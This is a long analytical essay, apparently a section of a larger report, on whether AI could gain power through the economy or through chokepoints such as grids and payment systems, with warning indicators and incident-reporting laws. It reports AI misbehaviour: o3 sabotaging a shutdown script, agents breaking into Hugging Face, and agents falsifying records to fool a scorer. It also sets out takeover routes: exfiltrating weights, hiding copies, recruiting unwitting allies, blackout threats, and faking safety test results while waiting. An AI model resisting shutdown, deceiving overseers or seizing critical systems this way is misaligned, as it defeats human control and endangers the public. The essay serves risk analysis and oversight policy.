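These pauses are good evidence that the companies still controlled their models, but weaker evidence that they could stop a system that was trying to avoid being stopped. The models ran on machines that the companies owned or rented, and staff chose when to end the work. Turning off a model that customers depend on would also be a harder decision than the August pauses, which left existing products running, so no hospital or bank had to manage without them.

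Some models have resisted being shut down in tests. In 2025 the research group Palisade told OpenAI's o3 to let itself be switched off, and o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs. The model may have been trying to finish its task, and the test gave it easy access to the script. A power switch on a wall is harder to sabotage, but it only works if somebody is willing to use it.

### RAND's study of extinction

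The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied the most extreme use an AI could make of physical systems, killing everyone. Michael Vermeer, the study's lead author, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of three started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

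A report quoted in The Sociable concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. A combination of engineered pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. According to the report, a few hundred million tonnes of extremely strong greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, though "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental" in this.

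According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people, because it would have to finish the job after society had begun to collapse

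An AI that wanted power over people would not need to be able to run the power stations itself, because the people it ruled would do that. Its objective could be almost anything that people stood in the way of. It would still need help and control of physical systems. Secrecy would be harder to maintain, because the AI would have to reveal itself to bargain.

### When would anyone believe the threat?

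If an AI system threatened to shut down the grid that powered its own data centres, people might reasonably think it was bluffing. Whether they were right would depend on what the AI expected to happen if it gave in.

Suppose the AI values continuing to run at 1 and having every copy of itself destroyed at 0. If it gives in, people will switch it off but keep its files, which it values at s because somebody might run it again. If it carries out the threat, it has a chance q of surviving, so it will do so only if q is greater than s. If people are certain to delete it even if it gives in, s is 0, and a 1 percent chance of survival is enough for it to carry out the threat. If being stored is worth 0.3 to it, it needs a chance above 30 percent.

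So people could make such threats less believable by treating a system less harshly if it gives in than if it holds out. Anthropic did something like this in November 2025, when it promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It made the promise partly because some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. This would help only with a system that believed the promise and cared about being stored.

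The calculation also assumes that an AI cares about its own survival. An AI that cared only about some result might accept its own destruction if that made the result more likely. A copy might do the same if it expected other copies to survive and carry on. At Hugging Face, some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, which suggests that a copy might not put itself first.

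An actor can also make a threat without risking everything at once. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat can work even if nobody would deliberately carry it out in full, as long as it creates some risk of disaster. Iran kept the price of oil up and hundreds of ships at anchor by attacking a small share of the tankers crossing the strait. More than 26 tankers a day crossed in the first 19 days of November, and if that pace continued for another week, the attacks that month hit about one in 40. An AI could similarly black out one district for an hour and offer to stop. It could carry out a threat that small without risking everything, but people could also put up with it for a while and would use the time to find the AI.

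### Could brief control lead to lasting power?

Defenders of the chokepoint view can accept that an AI would lose a long standoff. Their best reply is that the AI would need to keep control only until it had used it to get something more durable. It might block attempts to shut it down, win human allies, or wait while people automated the work it still depended on.

An AI would **block shutdown** mostly by copying itself. The weights of DeepSeek's V3, a large model that anyone can download, take up about 700 gigabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits a second could transfer them in less than ten minutes, so even a short loss of control over a data centre's network could be enough. At 10 megabits a second the transfer would take six and a half days, which is why some developers limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold their models. A stolen copy can't run without expensive chips, and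 those chips have an owner who pays for the electricity. The AI could hide on hacked machines, or earn money and rent machines.

**Human allies** could solve that problem, since they can sign leases and pay bills. Cortés survived being driven out of Tenochtitlán because the Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to help him. An AI driven out of one company might likewise find a rival company or a hostile government willing to run it. Allies can also turn a modest position into a powerful one. When Stalin became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922, his colleagues thought the job was mostly administrative, but he used its influence over appointments to fill the party with people who owed him their careers. Within about seven years he had pushed aside every rival. He didn't have to build an economy or an army, because the state already had both. But he was a senior member of the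 party, and few of the officials he promoted would have taken a job from an AI they knew to be in revolt, so an AI would do better with allies who didn't know what they were helping.

Waiting requires the least of the AI. Every year, people build more robots and automate more of the power stations and chip factories that an AI would need. A system with hidden access to a few critical networks could leave those networks alone and behave well while people made it less dependent on them. It might use its access only to protect this process, for instance by making the results of a safety test look better than they were.

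Copying itself makes an AI harder to shut down but easier to find. Suppose each hidden copy has a 0.1 percent chance of being discovered each month, and that finding one exposes the rest. A single copy would have a 98 percent chance of staying hidden for two years, but 100 copies would have only about a 9 percent chance of all staying hidden (0.999^2,400). These numbers are invented, and the discoveries would not be independent, but an AI that wanted both secrecy and the protection of many copies would face this trade-off.

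Secrecy also gets harder to maintain over time. If the AI needed five more years of automation, its monthly risk of discovery would have to stay below about 1.2 percent for it to have an even chance of remaining hidden that long. This is possible, since Volt Typhoon went undetected for that long in some networks. The agents at Hugging Face lasted two and a half days, though they weren't trying hard to hide from people.

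The waiting route also partly supports the output-share view. By the time the AI no longer needed people, machines would be doing most of the work that keeps an economy going, as that view requires. Early control of a chokepoint would have stopped people from changing course before then, but it would not have removed the requirement. People who noticed in the meantime could stop automating, or keep enough staff and manual controls to run the essential systems without AI. This would be expensive, and they would have to start while the AI still appeared to be behaving well.

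## What warning does each view lead us to expect?

If AI has to run most of the economy before it holds power, people should see warning signs in growth figures, payrolls and wages. If control of a few critical systems is enough, those figures could look normal until an AI used that control. Forecasters have argued since 2018 about which signs would appear first.

### What did Christiano mean by a slow takeoff?

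*Takeoff* is the period in which AI's influence on the world grows from little to overwhelming. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

World output has recently grown by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in 23 years. Doubling it in four years takes growth of 19 percent a year, nearly twice China's rate in its fastest decade, so "slow" is a slightly odd word for such a takeoff. AI Impacts notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had reserved the word for takeoffs that last decades or centuries.

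Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, he argues, someone will have built one nearly as good, and it will already have produced growth almost as fast and military abilities almost as great. If he is right, people would have years to notice. He still puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

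Even a slow takeoff could feel sudden. The discussion of the forum post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* includes a simple model in which AI can replace people perfectly and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 1, the last years before the first one-year doubling look like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth that year | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
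| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – | 1% |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% | 25% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% | 75% |

Total output almost doubles between year 0 and year 4, and would fully double with a little ordinary growth in human output. It then doubles again in year 5, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. But the growth in year 1 could be mistaken for that of an ordinary good year. People would have about two years between the first growth figure too high to explain away and the point at which AI did half of all work.

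Christiano's claim is about the order of events. Even if AI could gain power with a small share of output, growth might still come first. If he is right, someone who watches only the economy will get some warning on either view.

### Why might the point of no return come first?

Kokotajlo, who wrote about Cortés and Pizarro as precedents, replied in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that the important date is the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. This could be the day of a visible takeover, but he expects it to come earlier, perhaps when a dangerous system finishes training or goes into use.

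His main argument is that faster growth and the point of no return would be two separate effects of AI's abilities. Each requires its own set of abilities and follows them after its own delay. Anyone who expects the two effects to arrive together has to show that the sets of abilities are closely related and that the delays are similar.

Whether rapid growth comes early enough to serve as a warning depends on the length of the delays. Suppose AI becomes good enough to transform the economy in year 0 and good enough to win a political struggle in year 2. Winning the struggle takes one year, so the point of no return comes in year 3. If firms need six years to redesign their work and build robots, growth takes off in year 6, three years too late to serve as a warning. If they need only one year, growth takes off in year 1, two years before the point of no return.

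Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the economic effect might be the slower one:

- **Cost.** To replace workers across the economy, AI has to be cheaper than they are. To be the power behind a political faction, a single very clever system might be enough, even at $1 million a day. That is $365 million a year, or about 0.0003 percent of world GDP.
- **A lower bar.** A misaligned AI might only have to neutralise its opponents. If the method meant to make it safe had failed, it would have to convince the authorities that the method had worked, and many respected people would probably be saying so already.
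- **Secrecy.** Rival superpowers might keep their best AI for themselves, so that it never reached the market.
- **Persuasion.** AI tools for persuading people could damage public debate so badly that societies could no longer agree on what to do about AI.

In 2020, Kokotajlo described the opposition as a tiny group of researchers and bloggers. That description is out of date now that California is suing OpenAI over its agents, and an AI would have many more people to convince. His reason about cost holds up better. Of his reasons, it also gives the most direct support to the chokepoint view, because it describes an AI with great influence and hardly any share of output.

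He also argues that if the abilities that matter for power all arrive together, AI will quickly go from doing nothing important to doing everything well, and growth will pick up only after the point of no return. If they arrive separately, he says, the ones that speed up the economy could come before or after the ones that threaten people. The first case assumes that progress is fast as well as broad. Christiano could accept that the abilities arrive together and still expect several years in which AI does everything fairly well, which would be enough to change the economy.

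### Had Europe already won by 1700?

Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European ships already dominated the world's oceans, with ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. The industrial revolution didn't begin until around 1760, and world growth didn't accelerate until around 1850. He thinks that by 1700 the point of no return had already passed for much of the rest of the world. It was fairly clear by then whose culture would dominate the world, which nobody could have predicted in 1000 AD.

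He also counts most of the Americas and the East Indies as under direct European rule by then. This is an overestimate, since Indigenous peoples still controlled most of North America and the Dutch held only parts of what is now Indonesia.

One commenter objected that growth in Britain was already extraordinary by 1700. Its population grew by about 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, and by 0.39 percent a year between 1500 and 1700. Both rates are tiny by modern standards, but even the first was faster than the world's average over the previous several thousand years. The commenter compared this to an American economy that doubles in 15 years and then again in seven, with strange things clearly happening during the second doubling, a pattern that would not surprise Christiano.

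Kokotajlo answered that historians of the time could have attributed the early growth to recovery from disasters, but he accepted that the case supports him less than he had thought. He also agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better guide than world GDP, because growth would speed up there first. Someone watching only world GDP in 1700 would have missed a change visible in Britain.

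Kokotajlo wrote that the point of no return could come before growth speeds up, at the same time or years afterwards, and he called his view a strong opinion, lightly held. In a later note he added that the point of no return will probably come first. Christiano had told Kokotajlo that he still expected growth to speed up first, partly because AI products would take much less time to develop than earlier technologies did.

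### Wouldn't such a capable AI be worth selling?

Christiano's side has a good reply to the chokepoint view. An AI that could take over a country's payment system would understand banking, software and people well enough to do many jobs. Its developer would have spent billions on it and would want to earn the money back. Firms would buy it, and the effects would appear in sales, employment and eventually growth. For an AI to seize critical systems without any earlier economic sign, its owners would have to forgo an enormous amount of money.

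The growth of AI revenue is some evidence for the gradual view. Suppose someone expects a sudden takeoff and thinks annual AI revenue just before it could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold steps in that range equally likely. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, about $131 billion, is already past four of those steps, so this person would have given revenue only about a 30 percent chance of getting this high before takeoff. Someone who expected huge revenue before takeoff would have been sure of it. The evidence therefore favours the gradual view by a factor of about three.

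Someone who expects a sudden takeoff can reply that the dangerous AI will be a different kind of AI from today's, so we can't learn about it from sales of today's products. This is a reasonable defence, but it gets harder to maintain as today's products do more.

**Adoption delays** weaken the reply. American factories got less than 5 percent of their mechanical power from electric motors in 1899, 17 years after Edison opened his first power stations. AI should spread faster, since firms can use it over their existing connections, but it may also improve faster. Davidson built a model for Open Philanthropy to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. The median estimate is about three years, with a 10 percent chance of less than ten months and a 10 percent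 chance of more than 12 years.

Davidson measures what AI could do because bottlenecks might keep GDP from showing it, and his model leaves out most delays in putting AI to use. If those delays were also three years, firms would still be using AI that could do a fifth of cognitive tasks when AI that could do all of them arrived. Davidson thinks the more capable AI could very likely disempower humanity for good if it wanted to. There would still have been an economic sign, since he estimates that automating a fifth of cognitive tasks is worth about $10 trillion a year, but it would reflect what the best AI could do three years earlier.

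Regulation could widen the gap. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, a short forum post, suggests that governments might keep AI out of housing and medicine, so that GDP would miss much of its progress. Kokotajlo reports a stronger suggestion from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, that rules might hold AI back until it is powerful enough to get round them. However, governments also regulate banks, telecoms and power stations heavily, so rules that slow the economic signs would also slow the handover of these chokepoints, though they would not stop an AI that broke in.

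Withheld models are a bigger problem for Christiano's side. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so it had earned nothing from customers. Developers have the most reason to hold back the models they fear most, so revenue is least informative about those models.

After these tests, the reply is still strong for an AI that is good at everything, but fairly weak for one that is unusually good at hacking. The economic signs of a generally capable AI might appear late, but it is hard to believe there would be none.

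GDP is also a poor measure of very uneven change. Suppose half of what people buy becomes ten times cheaper to make and the other half stays the same. A basket of goods that used to cost $100 would then cost $55. If the first half had become 10,000 times cheaper, the basket would cost about $50. A thousandfold difference in what AI can do would therefore change the price of the basket by about a tenth.

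### What do the economic figures show now?

In the third quarter of 2026, workers in American businesses outside farming received 53.0 percent of the value of output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). (This measure covers less of the economy than the earlier figure of 60 percent of GDP.) The output-share view predicts a fall like this, but labour's share has been dropping since about 2000, long before language models could do people's jobs. AI may have added to the decline recently, but the figure alone can't separate its effect from those of trade, weaker unions and larger firms.

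Productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the same quarter, but by only 2.1 percent over the whole year. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.2 percent a year, up from 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle and equal to the average since 1947, according to the Greek news site Newmoney. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) reports that output from these businesses was 2.3 percent higher than a year earlier. At that pace, output would take 30 years to double.

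The job figures don't show mass replacement either. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Unemployment still fell to 4 percent, partly because 178,000 people left the workforce. Hiring averaged 70,000 jobs a month in 2026, up from 9,700 in 2025. One economist expects it to slow to 50,000 a month in the first half of 2027 because of higher interest rates and companies using AI for work that people used to do.

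For now, AI is creating a lot of manual work. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that data-centre construction reached an annual pace of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the year before. Factories, which had shed 113,000 jobs in 2025, added 101,000 in the first ten months of 2026, and construction firms added 95,000. The article attributes these gains partly to the data-centre boom. Job losses might therefore not be the first warning, because employment could rise early in a transition that later reduces it, much as wages rise before they collapse in the model of gradual disempowerment.

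### What should people watch for at the chokepoints?

On the chokepoint view, growth, wages and employment could all look normal while AI gained the ability to stop or run something that everyone needs. The warning signs would be how much authority people give AI agents, how often agents gain unauthorized access to systems, how long they keep that access, and whether anyone could do the agents' work without them.

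| View | Indicator | Warning sign | Latest reading | Who measures it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-share | World growth | Well above 3% a year, on the way to 19% | About 3% | World Bank, IMF |
| Output-share | Labour's share of income | A rapid fall | 53.0% in US business, a record low after a long decline | US Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Output-share | Firms' use of AI | Most firms, for most tasks | Roughly a fifth of US firms use it for anything | US Census Bureau |
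| Output-share | Employment | Lasting job losses in many occupations | US unemployment 4% | US Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Chokepoint | Permissions given to agents | Agents can act on critical systems without approval | 2% of AI uses in British finance were fully autonomous in 2024 | Occasional surveys |
| Chokepoint | Unauthorised access by agents | More break-ins, at more important systems | OpenAI has warned more than 100 organisations | No public register |
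| Chokepoint | Time to detection | Agents stay hidden for longer | 12 days in July 2026, minutes in September | Companies, after some incidents |
| Chokepoint | Manual fallbacks | Operators can't run the service without AI | Unknown | Almost nobody in public |

Governments publish all the output-share indicators every year, and many of them every month, but they publish almost nothing regular about the chokepoint indicators. This is partly because statisticians have measured work and income for a century, while people only recently began giving software agents authority over payments. The gap skews the debate, because the figures everyone can look up are reassuring ones from the view that expects slow change.

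The survey figures count every firm that uses AI, however little authority the firm gives it. The Census Bureau's figure was under 4 percent in late 2023 and has risen since, partly because the Bureau broadened its survey question.

The data on chokepoints are hard to interpret even where they exist. A rise in reported break-ins might mean that agents are misbehaving more or that companies have become better at noticing. Average detection times also leave out intrusions that nobody has found yet, and Volt Typhoon's went undetected for years.

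Permissions and fallbacks don't have this problem, because an operator can check them without catching anyone. A clearing house can find out which commands its agents can give without approval. It could also switch the agents off one Sunday and see how long the staff could keep payments moving. A regulator that collected such results from every large bank could see how many depend on the same model, which no single bank can see. Publishing each company's results would help attackers by showing them which utilities can't run without their software. Publishing a national average would be much less risky.

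### Who has to report an incident, and how fast?

Several laws now require developers or infrastructure operators to report incidents:

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful AI models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery. If lives are in imminent danger, 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
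| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | The state | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU cybersecurity directive, NIS2 | Operators in energy, transport, water, telecoms and other sectors | A national authority or response team | First warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 |
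| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks and other financial firms | Their financial supervisor | 4 hours after they classify an incident as major, and at most 24 after they notice it |
| New York's financial cybersecurity rule | Banks and insurers licensed by the state | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom payment |

A 2022 U.S. federal law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours. The duty starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect, and the agency missed its original October 2025 deadline for issuing it.

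AI developers mostly have longer to report incidents than banks do. The EU's act requires a report "without undue delay", but the specific deadlines come from a voluntary code. Under the code, developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in 2025, and Meta refused.

All of these deadlines run from when somebody knows or decides that an incident has happened. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet on 8 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that they had attacked Hugging Face. If the attack was reportable, the deadline was 4 August in California (27 days after 8 July) and 25 July under the EU code (17 days), and New York's rule, had it been in force, would have set it at about 23 July (15 days). A shorter legal deadline would have saved some time, but under the New York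 rule most of the delay would have come from OpenAI not noticing what its agents had done.

It is unclear whether the July attack had to be reported under California law. Most of the law's definition of a "critical safety incident" requires death, injury or a catastrophe, but one part instead covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Many of the agents falsified records, but apparently to fool an automatic scorer, so it is arguable whether this part applies.

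SB 53 covers models that nobody has bought. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they agree another schedule. This is useful because a withheld model doesn't appear in sales figures. But the public won't see these summaries or the incident reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the office must publish anonymised summaries of incidents once a year.

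None of these laws requires a company to report that it has given AI more authority. If a bank let an AI agent approve transfers and dismissed the staff who used to do it, the bank would not have to report the change. Reporting laws can reveal break-ins and breakdowns, so they could warn us of the sudden version of the chokepoint view, but they would miss the slow version, in which people willingly hand control of the systems to AI.

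### What has to happen before a sign becomes a warning?

Kokotajlo proposed judging the speed of AI takeoff by signs other than economic growth. He would call a takeoff slow if, before the point of no return, there are small failures that people can learn from, the leading AI systems differ from one another, many more people worry about AI, several projects are close to the lead, and the world is visibly strange. By most of these tests, 2026 looks like part of a slow takeoff, although economic growth is ordinary. But the tests apply to the years just before the point of no return, and nobody can yet say whether 2026 is one of them.

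A small failure is useful as a warning only if someone notices it, understands it and acts on it, and each of those steps failed separately in 2026. OpenAI misjudged the early alert of 27 June, and in September it took two hours to stop an agent that its systems had detected within minutes. Iran had threatened for decades to close the Strait of Hormuz. Everybody understood the threat, but the pipelines its neighbours had built could not carry all their oil.

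Economic signs are easy to see but hard to interpret. If growth reached 7 percent, many people would be richer, and economists would argue about whether it would last. Governments would be reluctant to slow growth, particularly if they thought a rival country would not slow its own. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to have this effect. A record low in labour's share of income has so far not led to any attempt to limit AI's part in the economy.

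Once someone has seen them, warning signs at a chokepoint are easier to act on than signs across the whole economy. A power company that finds it can no longer run its substations by hand can train a few dozen engineers, which costs far less than giving up AI. It doesn't have to settle whether AI would seek power, because the same engineers would be useful after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack. But the company has to look for the problem first, and at present it usually has no legal duty or commercial reason to publish what it finds.
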